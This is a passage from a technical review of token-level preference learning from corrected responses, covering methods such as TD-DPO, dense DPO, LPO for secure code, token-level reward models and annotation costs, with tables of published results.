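Plain DPO made the model worse at ending its replies. A language model stops by producing a special end-of-text token. Lai and colleagues gave each model a test prompt followed by the correct reply and measured the probability that this token would come next. The probability was much lower for DPO than for the fine-tuned starting model, while TD-DPO stayed close to the starting model. When the models continued for 16 more tokens, DPO's probability of stopping remained lower throughout, and in more cases it never rose above 0.3. In one example, the child says that excavators have wings. The DPO model corrected the mistake but then repeatedly asked what type of machine it was.

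The table shows the effect on whole replies. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same reply. SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over the tokens in the reply and uses no reference model.

| Training on Qwen2.5-7B | Mean length, tempting prompts (tokens) | Replies of 30 tokens or more | Repetition | Mean length, ordinary dialogue (tokens) | Repetition, ordinary dialogue |
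|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.5 | 2.2% | 0.98% | 10.3 | 0.58% |
| DPO | 17.8 | 10.4% | 4.13% | 19.3 | 4.34% |
| SimPO | 7.9 | 1.1% | 0.36% | 9.1 | 0.31% |
| TD-DPO | 7.8 | 0.6% | 0.33% | 10.3 | 0.94% |

SimPO, which uses no edit labels, also avoided the repetition, although only 77.5% of its replies held firm. So the repetition is partly a problem of length. In the training pairs, the chosen reply averages 16.3 characters and the rejected one 12.8. DPO lowers the probability of everything in the rejected reply, and in the usual implementation that includes the end-of-text token. A model can learn from this to avoid stopping early. TD-DPO halves that penalty because the end-of-text token is a kept token. This explanation fits the figures, but Lai and colleagues did not test it.

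They did measure drift, the change in a token's negative log-likelihood relative to the fine-tuned starting model, on the correct replies. DPO and TD-DPO moved the edited tokens by nearly the same amount, but DPO moved the kept tokens further. TD-DPO still caused some drift. On ordinary therapy dialogue, the average negative log-likelihood of the reference replies was 2.25 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.51 after TD-DPO and 2.71 after DPO, so TD-DPO avoided a little under half of DPO's increase.

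### Why it matters which response has the weights

Weighting only the rejected response has a consequence that Lai and colleagues do not discuss, but that follows directly from the loss. Under plain DPO, the opening that two responses share cancels out of the margin. Under TD-DPO, each token of that opening has weight 1 in the chosen response and 0.5 in the rejected one. If the first edit is at position $f$, the margin keeps the term

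$$\beta\sum_{t<f}(1-0.5)\,a_t=0.5\,\beta\sum_{t<f}a_t$$

Gradient descent therefore raises the probability of the shared opening, half as strongly as that of the chosen response's edited tokens. In effect, TD-DPO includes weak supervised fine-tuning on text that both versions contain.

The ablations in the paper's appendix allow a rough check. Lai and colleagues moved the weights of 2 and 0.5 to the chosen response only, applied them to both responses, and ran a masked version that gives kept tokens zero weight in both. The fourth column below is calculated from the weights.

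| Version | Kept-token weight, chosen | Kept-token weight, rejected | Net weight on the shared opening | Replies that held firm | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-DPO (rejected only) | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 92.3% | 0.33% |
| Both responses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 90.1% | 1.41% |
| Chosen only | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 80.8% | 5.28% |
| Masked, both responses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87.9% | 0.45% |
| Plain DPO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 86.8% | 4.13% |

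The results in the first three rows follow the net weight. The version that lowers the probability of the shared opening held firm least often and repeated itself most. Drift on kept tokens follows the same order, smallest for TD-DPO and largest for the chosen-only version. Lai and colleagues attribute the chosen-only result to stronger updates on the kept tokens of the chosen response, but that version halves the weight of those tokens. The net weight is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. Masked and plain DPO both have a net weight of zero on the opening yet differ widely in repetition, so the kept tokens after the first edit must also matter. A cleaner test would give the shared opening equal weights in both responses and leave TD-DPO otherwise unchanged.

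After the first edit, TD-DPO reduces the problem with kept tokens but doesn't remove it. In the earlier "July" example, plain DPO left a net downward push of up to 0.45 (in units of $\beta\sigma(-m)$). Halving the push in the original, from 0.50 to 0.25, still leaves a net downward push of 0.20. The extra push on the opening also reinforces any fault the editor overlooked there, whereas in plain DPO the gradients on such a fault cancel.

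The double weight on rejected edits creates a different risk at the edit itself, because the loss can now favour likelihood displacement. In the previous section's example, plain DPO gave the same loss whether the chosen token fell from 0.40 to 0.20 or rose to 0.80, since it ended up ten times as likely as the rejected token in both cases. With $\beta=1$ and a weight of 2 on the rejected token, the loss is 0.005 if the chosen token falls and 0.020 if it rises. The measured drift on edited tokens suggests that TD-DPO did no worse than DPO in this respect, but a developer who raised the weight well above 2 would have reason to watch for displacement.

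### Dense DPO on corrected image descriptions

Models that describe images often hallucinate, mentioning things that are not there. The invented detail is usually a small part of an otherwise faithful answer. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) still gives this as a reason to look for finer credit assignment, because popular reinforcement learning methods reward the response as a whole.

An early remedy, *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023), marks chunks of a single response as preferred, dispreferred or neutral. Its loss, fine-grained DPO, raises the likelihood of preferred chunks and lowers that of dispreferred ones, each relative to the base model. It ignores neutral chunks, which makes it a form of hard masking. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, objected that such labels do not show the model what it should have written in place of the invented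 detail, so they asked annotators to correct the hallucinated segments.

The annotators corrected about 1,400 responses from Muffin, an open vision-language model with a 13-billion-parameter language component. A corrected response averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The training loss, dense DPO, replaces the log-probability of each response with a weighted average over its tokens:

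$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{t\in K}\log p_t+\gamma\sum_{t\in E}\log p_t\Bigr],\qquad N=|K|+\gamma|E|$$

Here $K$ is the set of kept tokens in the response, $E$ is the set of edited tokens, and $p_t$ is the model's probability for token $t$. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma=5$, so an edited token counts five times as much as a kept one in both the chosen and rejected responses. Dividing by $N$ stops longer responses from getting higher scores.

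This division also breaks the cancellation of the shared opening. In the Apollo pair, $N$ is 26 for the revision and 41 for the original. A kept token is weighted 1/26 in the revision and 1/41 in the original, so the opening has a small positive net weight. The net weight is negative when a correction adds more tokens than it removes, so using dense DPO on corrections that mostly fill in missing detail would unintentionally make the shared opening slightly less likely.

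Human judges checked responses to 146 test prompts for hallucinations of any kind.

| Training | Responses with a hallucination | Number of 146 |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin (start) | 74.7% | 109 |
| Fine-tuning on visual questions only | 65.1% | 95 |
| Corrections with plain DPO | 57.5% | 84 |
| Corrections with dense DPO | 55.5% | 81 |

The corrections helped even with plain DPO, and the token weights improved the count by only three responses. Dense DPO reduced responses with position errors from 17 to 11, raised those with number errors from 17 to 21, and left object errors unchanged. The paper also reports a gain of about two points on MMHal-Bench, but 96 of the 146 prompts come from that benchmark, so the gain doesn't independently confirm the result.

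Yu and colleagues also found that 200 corrected responses reduced hallucination about as much as 2,000 ranked pairs from another project. This is the paper's stronger result, and it concerns the data rather than the weighting.

### Localized preference optimization for secure code

The largest gain from edit labels is in secure programming, where a program with a security hole and its repaired version are often nearly identical. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), from Stony Brook University, Microsoft Research and the University of Central Florida, presents *localized preference optimization* (LPO). LPO uses a hard mask in the preference term and adds a second term for the tokens the mask leaves out.

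GPT-4o wrote insecure Python code, a repaired version and an explanation of the flaw, working from a list of 534 known security issues and 75 libraries that often cause them. The repaired version still had a problem in 37.4% of cases, so two automatic code analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, checked it and GPT-4o revised it once, which reduced the share to 12.7%. More rounds reduced it further but produced overcomplicated code. The final set contains 9,987 pairs.

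Each model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to write an explanation $R$ of the possible flaw and then the secure code. LPO then compares the secure code $y^+$ with the insecure code $y^-$. A mask $m$ is 1 on tokens that differ between the two versions and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma)-\alpha\sum_{t:\,m^+_t=0}\log\pi_\theta(y^+_t),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_t m^+_t\log\pi_\theta(y^+_t)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_t m^-_t\log\pi_\theta(y^-_t)$$

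where the second term also covers the tokens of $R$. The preference term comes from SimPO and has no reference model. The constant $\gamma$, set to 5.4, is the margin by which the secure code should win. With $\beta=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the kept tokens are far from ignored. In a 200-token program the formula gives an edited token of the secure version a push of at most $10/200=0.05$, the same as the push on each kept token. LPO therefore raises the probability of shared text on purpose, which TD-DPO does only as a side effect of its weights.

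The table gives the percentage of programs generated on Security Eval, one of four security benchmarks, that have at least one security issue according to the two analysers.

| Model | Off the shelf | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | SimPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.0 | 29.3 | 27.5 | 28.8 | 20.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 14.7 |
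| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 32.0 | 11.4 |

DPO and SimPO barely changed the fine-tuned models. Either whole-response losses have little effect when the paired responses are so similar, or the training in these runs was too light to show their effect. LPO cut the remaining insecure programs by roughly half on the three 7-billion-parameter models. It also gave the best result in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Phi-2 on the Asleep benchmark, where LPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning (73.9% against 64.3%).

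The analysers that judged the results also helped to clean the training data, so a model could learn to avoid their warnings without becoming equally safe in other respects. The comparison between losses is still fair, because DPO and SimPO trained on the same data and had the same advantage. Simple memorisation is also less likely to explain the results, because StarCoder2 with LPO wrote insecure code 16.6% of the time on Security Eval after the researchers removed from the training data every category of flaw that appears in Security Eval and in a second benchmark, compared with 11.4% with the full data.

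LPO made the models' code more secure but somewhat weakened their programming ability. On MBXP, a set of ordinary coding problems, all four models solved fewer problems on the first attempt with LPO than with supervised fine-tuning, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. On the other coding benchmark, HumanEvalX, Mistral-7B had the largest drop, with its success rate falling from 37.1% to 28.7%.

### Edit-level preferences in grammar correction

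Edit weights seem well suited to minimal-edit grammar correction, because the output is a set of small edits and systems are penalized for needless ones. Liang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2 and Mistral-v0.1 for this task with edit-wise preference optimization. Staruch and colleagues describe this method as a better fit for the task than standard supervised fine-tuning, and the study as the only work before their own in which a large language model beat other approaches on English minimal-edit benchmarks.

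Staruch and colleagues themselves used only supervised fine-tuning and changed the training data. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on sentences with errors and on correct sentences to copy unchanged. When the model was trained only on faulty sentences, 60.7% of its edits matched human corrections (precision), and it made 58.8% of the human corrections (recall). Adding the corrected sentences as examples to copy raised precision to 71.4% and lowered recall to 53.4%. Their best system, trained on the faulty sentences first and the correct ones last, scored 78.70 on the BEA-2019 test set, on a measure that weights precision above recall. By 2026, Karpo and Chernodub had reached 78.32 with Gemini 3.1 Pro by prompting alone.

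These scores compare whole systems built on different base models, so they do not isolate the contribution of an edit-level loss. They do show that a model can learn from examples of sound text to leave such text unchanged, which a positive weight on kept tokens also teaches.

### Hard masks or soft weights

A hard mask loses the most information when a correction only deletes something. Every token in the revision is then a kept token, so the chosen side of the masked margin is empty. Like FIGA's loss, the masked loss does not directly raise the probability of the word that should follow the deletion. Soft weights keep a weaker version of the comparison that plain DPO makes at that position. LPO's supervised term raises the probability of the whole revision, including that word.

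Lai and colleagues conclude that kept tokens are needed as anchors, because masking scored 87.9% and TD-DPO scored 92.3%. But those two runs also differ in which responses are weighted. A closer comparison is with the version that soft-weights both responses, which scored 90.1%. The difference is four replies out of 182, and the masked model repeated itself less (0.45% against 1.41%). Masking alone was therefore only slightly worse than soft weighting, if at all, and most of TD-DPO's advantage over masking may come from pushing up the probability of the shared opening.

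The LPO ablations on StarCoder2 separate the mask from the support for kept text.

| Version of LPO | Insecure programs, Security Eval | Problems solved at first attempt, HumanEvalX |
|---|---|---|
| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| No mask (equivalent to SimPO) | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Mask, no supervised term on the rest | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 31.6% | 38.2% |

The mask produced the whole security gain, but using it without the supervised term lowered programming ability by 11 points compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers found that models trained this way sometimes write code that is incoherent or will not parse, which the analysers can mistake for secure code. The 8.0% figure may therefore make the models look more secure than they are.

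In FIGA, a positive weight on kept tokens lowered the average score, but FIGA trained on deliberately low-scoring responses and has no reference model to limit drift. Kept text in nearly correct code or short therapy replies is mostly sound, so a positive weight is safer there. None of these studies compared a mask plus a supervised term with soft weights on the same pairs.

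## What happens when edits train a token-level reward model?

FIGA and the edit-weighted DPO losses train the language model only on texts that a reviser corrected. A token-level reward model trained on corrections can also score new responses, token by token, as the language model produces them during reinforcement learning. This requires training and running another model, and the language model learns from the reward model's predictions instead of from the corrections themselves.

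### A mean of token rewards

Xu and colleagues tried a simple version of this in 2024. They used *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator in which language models stand in for human annotators and judges. It supplies 10,000 instructions with preference pairs for the reward model and 20,000 unlabelled instructions for PPO. Xu and colleagues replaced the preferred response in each pair with Claude 2's minimal edit of the less preferred one. In one example, a response names iron as the third most abundant element in the Earth's crust. Claude 2 changes "iron" to "aluminum" and then has to rewrite a later sentence about what iron does.

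Their reward model gives each token a reward $r_t$ based on the prompt and the text so far, and the reward of a response is the mean over its tokens. With $T^+$ and $T^-$ for the lengths of the revision and the original, the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(\frac{1}{T^+}\sum_t r^+_t-\frac{1}{T^-}\sum_t r^-_t\Bigr)$$

This loss contains no token labels. The reward model learns only that the revision is better, as it would from any preference pair, and has to work out the location from the similarity of the two texts. Splitting the difference of means into edited and kept tokens shows when it can:

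$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{T^+}\sum_{t\in E^+}r^+_t-\frac{1}{T^-}\sum_{t\in E^-}r^-_t}_{\text{edited tokens}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k\in K}\Bigl(\frac{r^+_k}{T^+}-\frac{r^-_k}{T^-}\Bigr)}_{\text{kept tokens}}$$

If each kept token has the same reward $r_k$ in both versions, the second part becomes $(1/T^+-1/T^-)\sum_K r_k$, which is zero when the two texts are equally long. In that case, the loss depends only on the edited tokens, and training raises the rewards of added tokens and lowers those of removed ones.

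Corrections often change a response's length. The Apollo revision has 14 tokens and the original has 17, so each kept token has a coefficient of $1/14-1/17\approx0.013$, about 18% of the coefficient on an added token. The loss raises the rewards of all eleven kept tokens because the revision is shorter. When a reviser adds missing detail, the revision is longer and the loss lowers the rewards of the kept tokens.

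The assumption of equal rewards is safe only for tokens before the first edit. After that, the reward model's input differs between the two versions, so it can score the same word differently. Nothing in the loss prevents the model from putting the whole difference in reward on the final token, as an ordinary reward model does. Xu and colleagues say they could not rigorously prove that their reward allocation works, particularly for the shortened loss, which covers only the edited tokens. The paper does not make clear whether they trained with that loss or the full one.

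The loss also cannot determine a constant added to every token's reward, because the constant changes both means equally. But PPO sums the token rewards along a response, so a positive constant rewards longer responses and a negative one rewards shorter ones. An ordinary reward model also has an arbitrary constant, but it is added only once per response and so does not favour any length. Xu and colleagues do not report response lengths, which would be useful because Dubois and colleagues found that both their human and their simulated annotators preferred longer answers.

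*TLCR* avoids part of the problem because its reward model trains on explicit token labels. The model's confidence in a token's label determines that token's reward, so tokens with uncertain labels get smaller rewards or penalties.

### Where the gain came from

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and had Claude compare its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training | Data for the reward model | Reward in PPO | Win rate against Davinci003 |
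|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | original preference pairs | whole response | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
| Fine-grained PPO | edited pairs | whole response | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| Fine-grained token-level PPO | edited pairs | each token | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

The edited data account for 4.7 of the 5.1 points. Token rewards add the other 0.4 points, about three of the simulator's 805 test instructions, which is far too few to distinguish from chance.

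Even the 4.7-point difference is between models scored by different judges. Xu and colleagues took the result for ordinary PPO from the AlpacaFarm study instead of training that model themselves. That study used 13 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, whereas Claude judged the new models. Claude 2 had also written the edits the new models learned from, so Claude may have favoured their wording.

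The baseline also learned from worse labels, because Dubois and colleagues flipped 25% of the simulated preferences to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators. In human evaluation, PPO trained on the noisy preferences beat Davinci003 43% of the time, while PPO trained on the more consistent preferences of a single GPT-4 prompt beat it 50% of the time. Cleaner whole-response labels therefore raised the win rate by 7 points without any edits, a larger gain than the edited data appear to have given. A fair test would have Claude choose between the original responses, train the baseline on those choices, and use one judge for every model.

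### An accuracy figure that is hard to compare

Xu and colleagues attribute their gain to a more accurate reward model. The model trained on edited data gave the better response a higher reward 85.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the model trained on the original pairs. They measured this "within the evaluation set" and do not say whether both models ranked the same pairs.

The 85.2% accuracy was probably measured on edited pairs, where the model only had to distinguish Claude's revision from the original and could do so partly by recognising Claude's style. That score would be much less plausible on unedited pairs. If the test labels contained the same 25% of flips as the training labels, even a perfect predictor of the underlying preferences would score only 75%. The preferences are hard to predict even without the flips, since Dubois and colleagues found that a single human annotator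 agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. The 27-point gap is therefore poor evidence that edits produce a better judge of quality.

### Faster reinforcement learning

Token rewards may help more with speed. On eight A100 GPUs, PPO reached its best performance in 2 hours with token rewards, while ordinary PPO took 4 hours. Training the token-level reward model took 0.3 hours, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary one. These times don't include the time Claude 2 took to make the edits.

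*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) offers an explanation. PPO evaluates a token by the rewards that follow it, discounted by distance. The next table compares a penalty of 1 at the end of the faulty Apollo sentence with the same penalty on "1968". It uses a typical discount of 0.95 per token and ignores the value model.

| Token | Blame if the penalty comes at the end | Blame if the penalty falls on "1968" |
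|---|---|---|
| "July" | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| "1968" | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| "Neil" | 0.81 | 0 |
| final full stop | 1.00 | 0 |

When a response gives a wrong year, a single penalty at the end puts the most blame on the final full stop, while a token-level penalty puts the most on the year, although the words before it still get a large share. A trained value model corrects some of the misplaced blame, but learning to do so takes time. This explanation fits the halved training time, but Xu and colleagues give no time for PPO with edited data and a whole-response reward, so the better data could account for some of the reduction.

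### RLMEC: rewards from a rewriting model

In RLMEC (reinforcement learning with minimum editing constraint), Chen and colleagues train a model to rewrite wrong solutions, using minimal corrections from Claude 2, and then use that model to compute token rewards. To score an attempt, the model reads the question, the correct solution and the attempt. The reward for each token of the attempt is the model's probability for that token, minus 0.5 and clipped, with different clipping limits for wrong and correct attempts.

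| Probability from the rewriting model | Reward in a wrong solution | Reward in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

These probabilities are meaningful because the model is trained to copy everything except the errors, so it gives sound words a high probability. A model that could rewrite freely would spread its probability over many good phrasings and give harmless words a low score. In one of the paper's examples, the attempt correctly explains that each number in a series is six times the one before, but then chooses the wrong option. Ideally, only the letter of that option gets a penalty.

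RLMEC uses these rewards directly in PPO's clipped update, without a value model, so a penalty on one token does not spread to its neighbours. However, the rewriting model needs the correct solution as input, so it can score any number of new attempts at a question, but only if the solution is known.

The other part of RLMEC, the imitation term, trains the language model on the rewritten solutions, with only the question as input, as in normal use. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of science and common-sense questions and four sets of mathematics problems. The starting points were LLaMA 2 models that had already been fine-tuned with supervised learning for each type of task.

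| Training | 7B, questions | 7B, mathematics | 13B, questions | 13B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.89 | 36.95 | 64.70 | 41.04 |
| PPO with a whole-response reward | 55.69 | 35.78 | 64.61 | 40.86 |
| DPO | 60.42 | 24.49 | 66.43 | 30.11 |
| Supervised training on correct and rewritten solutions | 60.85 | 38.12 | 66.30 | 42.96 |
| RLMEC | 62.12 | 38.23 | 68.61 | 44.31 |

RLMEC has the highest average in every column, but the simplest baseline, supervised training on the model's own correct solutions and the rewritten ones, comes within 0.1 to 2.3 points. FIGA, which two of the RLMEC researchers helped develop, did worse than the starting models on the question sets.

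### What each part of RLMEC contributes

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method from the 13-billion-parameter model. ECQA and ARC-Easy are question sets, GSM8K contains school math problems, and the last column covers the math questions in MMLU.

| Version | ECQA | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.12 | 62.46 | 56.63 | 41.27 |
| Imitation term only | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
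| Reinforcement learning and imitation, no token-level supervision | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Token-level reinforcement learning, no imitation | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |

Imitation alone gives about 70% of the average improvement. Token-level supervision adds 0.6 to 0.7 points on three of the tests and lowers the GSM8K score by 0.2 points. As in Xu and colleagues' results, the corrected text matters more than the token rewards.

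Without the imitation term, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.63% to 7.35%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the search space, since the rewards mark which tokens were wrong but the model has to find the right ones by trial. SALT's unlikelihood penalty had a milder form of the same weakness.

The rewriting model also worked best when it shared its base model with the language model being trained. The 7-billion-parameter language model did slightly worse on the question sets with a 13-billion-parameter rewriter (61.32%) than with a 7-billion-parameter one (62.12%). The researchers suggest that similar models give similar probabilities, so the rewriter's scores suit the text better. A developer may therefore need a new reward model for each language model.

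### Text2Grad: critiques in place of edits

In *Text2Grad*, Wang and colleagues derive token labels from written critiques. For summarization, GPT-4o reasons about a summary's quality, writes a short critique, then quotes up to two good phrases and two poor ones. Tokens in good phrases get a reward of +1, tokens in poor phrases get −1, and all others get 0. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to write the critique and quote the phrases for new responses, and PPO uses its output as token rewards. Unlike RLMEC's rewriter, the trained model doesn't need a correct solution, so it can score answers to new questions.

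A quoted phrase locates a fault but doesn't give the replacement, and it cannot mark an omission. In the paper's example, the critique is that a summary omits a writer's fear of rejection, but the phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which are at most indirectly related to the omission. An edit would have inserted the missing fact and labelled its tokens.

The trained reward model only partly reproduces GPT-4o's labels. On UltraFeedback's general questions, 46% of the tokens it marked as poor were also marked by GPT-4o, and it found only 22% of the tokens GPT-4o marked as poor. On code the figures were 84% and 71%, perhaps because GPT-4o saw software test results when labelling the code. Wang and colleagues argue that missed tokens only slow training, whereas rewards with the wrong sign push the model in the wrong direction.

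| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (problems solved, %) | General questions (AlpacaEval, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.195 | 61.1 | 22.6 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| PPO with a whole-response reward | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad, labels without prior reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad beat PPO on all three tasks, a clearer gain from token rewards than the two edit-based studies found. The gain depended on GPT-4o reasoning before it marked phrases. Without that step, token rewards did worse than a single reward on code and general questions.

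Labelling more tokens did not help either. In another test on summaries, dense labels covered about 70% of the tokens, compared with about 30% for quoted phrases, and ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, about its value at the start of training. According to Wang and colleagues, the extra labels fell mostly on function words. A correction that rewrites half an answer also labels many such words, which is another reason to keep edits small.

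### Token rewards in 2026

Recent work has mostly kept token-level rewards but stopped using corrections. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) most cleanly tests whether it matters which tokens receive a reward. It covers tasks in which a response earns several rewards, such as one for each formatting rule in the prompt. Its method and baseline compute identical rewards and differ only in whether each reward goes to the relevant tokens or to all tokens. Rewarding only the relevant tokens raised scores by 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, and by 1.3 and 1.6 points on writing database queries. *CoCA* (2026) similarly divides the credit for each item on a grading rubric among the tokens of a response.

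*CAPER* (2026) reports a less favourable result, also on database queries. Token-level rewards did worse than rewards for whole clauses of the query, and in several cases they did not beat a single reward for the finished query. Tokens, unlike clauses, are often not natural units of meaning in a query.

Other successors change the source of the feedback. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) trains the critic that writes the comments, and *Grad2Reward* (2026) derives dense rewards from a judge model's gradients, without edits. In grammar correction, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) stays closer to edits. It trains a reward model on preferences between corrections and adds a loss for predicting whether each marked error has been fixed. The marks are used only in training, after which the model takes the original sentence and a proposed correction and gives a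 single score. The locations of errors therefore improve the scorer without dividing its score among tokens.

### Scoring text that nobody corrected

The main advantage of a reward model is that it can score responses to instructions outside the edited data. Xu and colleagues edited responses to one set of instructions, then ran PPO on a different, larger set. A reward model can also score the language model's new outputs as it changes during training. With fixed corrections, the language model eventually stops making the mistakes that the reviser found, and it learns little from further training on them, as may have happened with SALT on T5-large.

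The language model can exploit the scorer's errors. Dubois and colleagues found that, with both human and simulated preferences, win rates rose and then fell as models earned more reward. Token-level rewards could make exploitation easier, since a model can collect reward by repeating favoured phrases or writing more. Xu and colleagues do not report whether the win rate of their token-level model also fell as PPO continued.

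## What do corrections cost compared with choosing between responses?

For any kind of label, an annotator first has to read the response. Choosing then takes one click, marking faults takes a few, and correcting them means typing replacements. Reading probably takes most of the time with long answers, so marking faults takes only a little longer than choosing. When annotators correct single sentences, typing takes most of the time, and a correction takes several times as long as a mark.

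Three studies timed human annotators. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared marking with correcting in translation. Wu and colleagues compared choosing with a task that combined marking and correcting. CH-Wang and colleagues measured how much time marking adds to choosing.

| Study | What the annotator read | Task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | one sentence and its translation | mark the wrong words | about 10 seconds |
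| | the same | correct the translation | about 50 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues | a question, source passages and one answer | mark the faults and correct them | about 6 minutes |
| | a question, source passages and four answers | compare all six pairs | about 6 minutes |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | a question, a document and two long answers | choose the better answer | 419 seconds |
| | the same | choose, mark spans and give reasons | 455 seconds |

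The translation times are estimates based on two reported results: correcting took about five times as long as marking, and 42 seconds longer.

### Marking errors or correcting them

Kreutzer and colleagues recruited ten native German speakers with advanced English, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, to check machine translations of TED talks. Each participant corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two tasks for a further 100. Correcting took 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character as marking (0.6 against 0.03) and five times as long. The paper's claim that marking needs "several orders of magnitude" less effort overstates these differences. Participants corrected before they marked, so practice may have made the marking a little faster.

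Like the phrases that Text2Grad quotes, a mark carries less information than a correction, because it cannot give a replacement or show that a word is missing or that the word order is wrong. When participants could choose, they marked 62% of the sentences, and they most often described correcting those that needed insertions or reordering. Yet 60% said they generally preferred correcting, even though marking was faster and they earned a flat 100 euros.

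Participants also made unnecessary corrections. They edited more than twice as many words as they marked, and left only 3 sentences untouched when correcting, compared with 273 (26%) when marking. Some of this gap comes from changes that marks cannot express, but Kreutzer and colleagues also found edits to translations that were already accurate and fluent. Part of the extra time that correcting took therefore went into changes that a minimal edit would leave out.

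The researchers then fine-tuned the model that had produced the translations, a recurrent network of a type that predates today's language models. They used ordinary supervised training for the corrections. For the marks, they trained on the original translations, weighting the log-probability of each unmarked token by 0.5 and each marked token by −0.5. FIGA later applied the same kind of penalty to removed tokens. In the table, TER is the number of edits needed to turn the output into a reference translation, as a percentage of the reference's length. BLEU measures the overlap in short word sequences with the reference.

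| Training data | TER (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.6 | 23.9 |
| All 1,035 corrected sentences | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| One fifth of the corrected sentences | 57.9 | 24.1 |
| All 1,042 marked sentences | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| The same sentences with random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 |
| Corrections reduced to one weight per sentence | 57.4 | 24.6 |
| Marks reduced to one weight per sentence | 57.6 | 24.5 |

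Collecting one fifth of the corrections took about as long as collecting all the marks, and training on them improved the model less. Marks became more efficient once total annotation time reached about 5.5 hours. In a small human evaluation, three raters slightly favoured corrections. They judged 49% of the correction-trained model's translations better than the starting model's and 35% worse, compared with 43% and 36% for the model trained on marks.

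The last two rows are less encouraging for token-level labels. Here the researchers gave every token in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words that the annotator had corrected or marked. This did not worsen TER for corrections, and worsened it by 0.2 points for marks. Knowing which words were wrong apparently mattered little in single sentences, which contain few words. It could matter more in an answer of several hundred words, which this experiment did not test.

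### Six minutes for one answer or four

Wu and colleagues report that fine-grained feedback costs no more than choosing between answers, since both tasks took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65 on average. But workers who chose read four answers to each question and compared all six possible pairs, while workers who gave fine-grained feedback read only one. For each fault, the feedback workers highlighted as little text as possible and picked one of five error types. They also listed the source sentences containing information the answer had left out, then corrected the answer with minimal local edits.

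Comparing only two answers would presumably take a worker less than six minutes, so marking and correcting an answer probably takes longer than making a single choice. It still takes much less time than writing an answer from scratch, which takes about 15 minutes according to the underlying question set's creators. In both tasks, workers also saw a human-written answer to the same question, and both would probably take longer without it.

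Wu and colleagues collected each kind of feedback on about 3,350 questions, at a cost of $1.65 per question, or roughly $5,500 for each kind. They trained one model on the fine-grained feedback and another on the choices between responses, then had annotators compare the two models' answers on 200 test questions. Annotators preferred the fine-grained model's answer 61 times and the other model's 49 times, with 90 ties. That difference could easily be due to chance. The fine-grained model did better on particular faults. For example, an automatic classifier found no factual error in 81.6% of its sentences, compared with 78.1% for the model trained on choices.

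Wu and colleagues used the workers' corrections only to estimate how complete other answers were, not as token labels. They did this by checking how much of the corrected answer's source material each one covered. For irrelevance and factual errors, they widened the workers' highlights to whole clauses or sentences and used those as the training signal.

### How an improvement chain is built

CH-Wang and colleagues (December 2025) argue that expert editing is mentally demanding and hard to scale, so they asked people only to mark faults and had the model repair them. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given the source document, wrote two answers to each question.

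Four annotators highlighted spans they liked or disliked in each answer and ticked reasons from a list, such as wordiness or factual error. The researchers compiled the list from comments written by three other annotators in a pilot study. After marking both answers, the four annotators chose the better one. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per answer.

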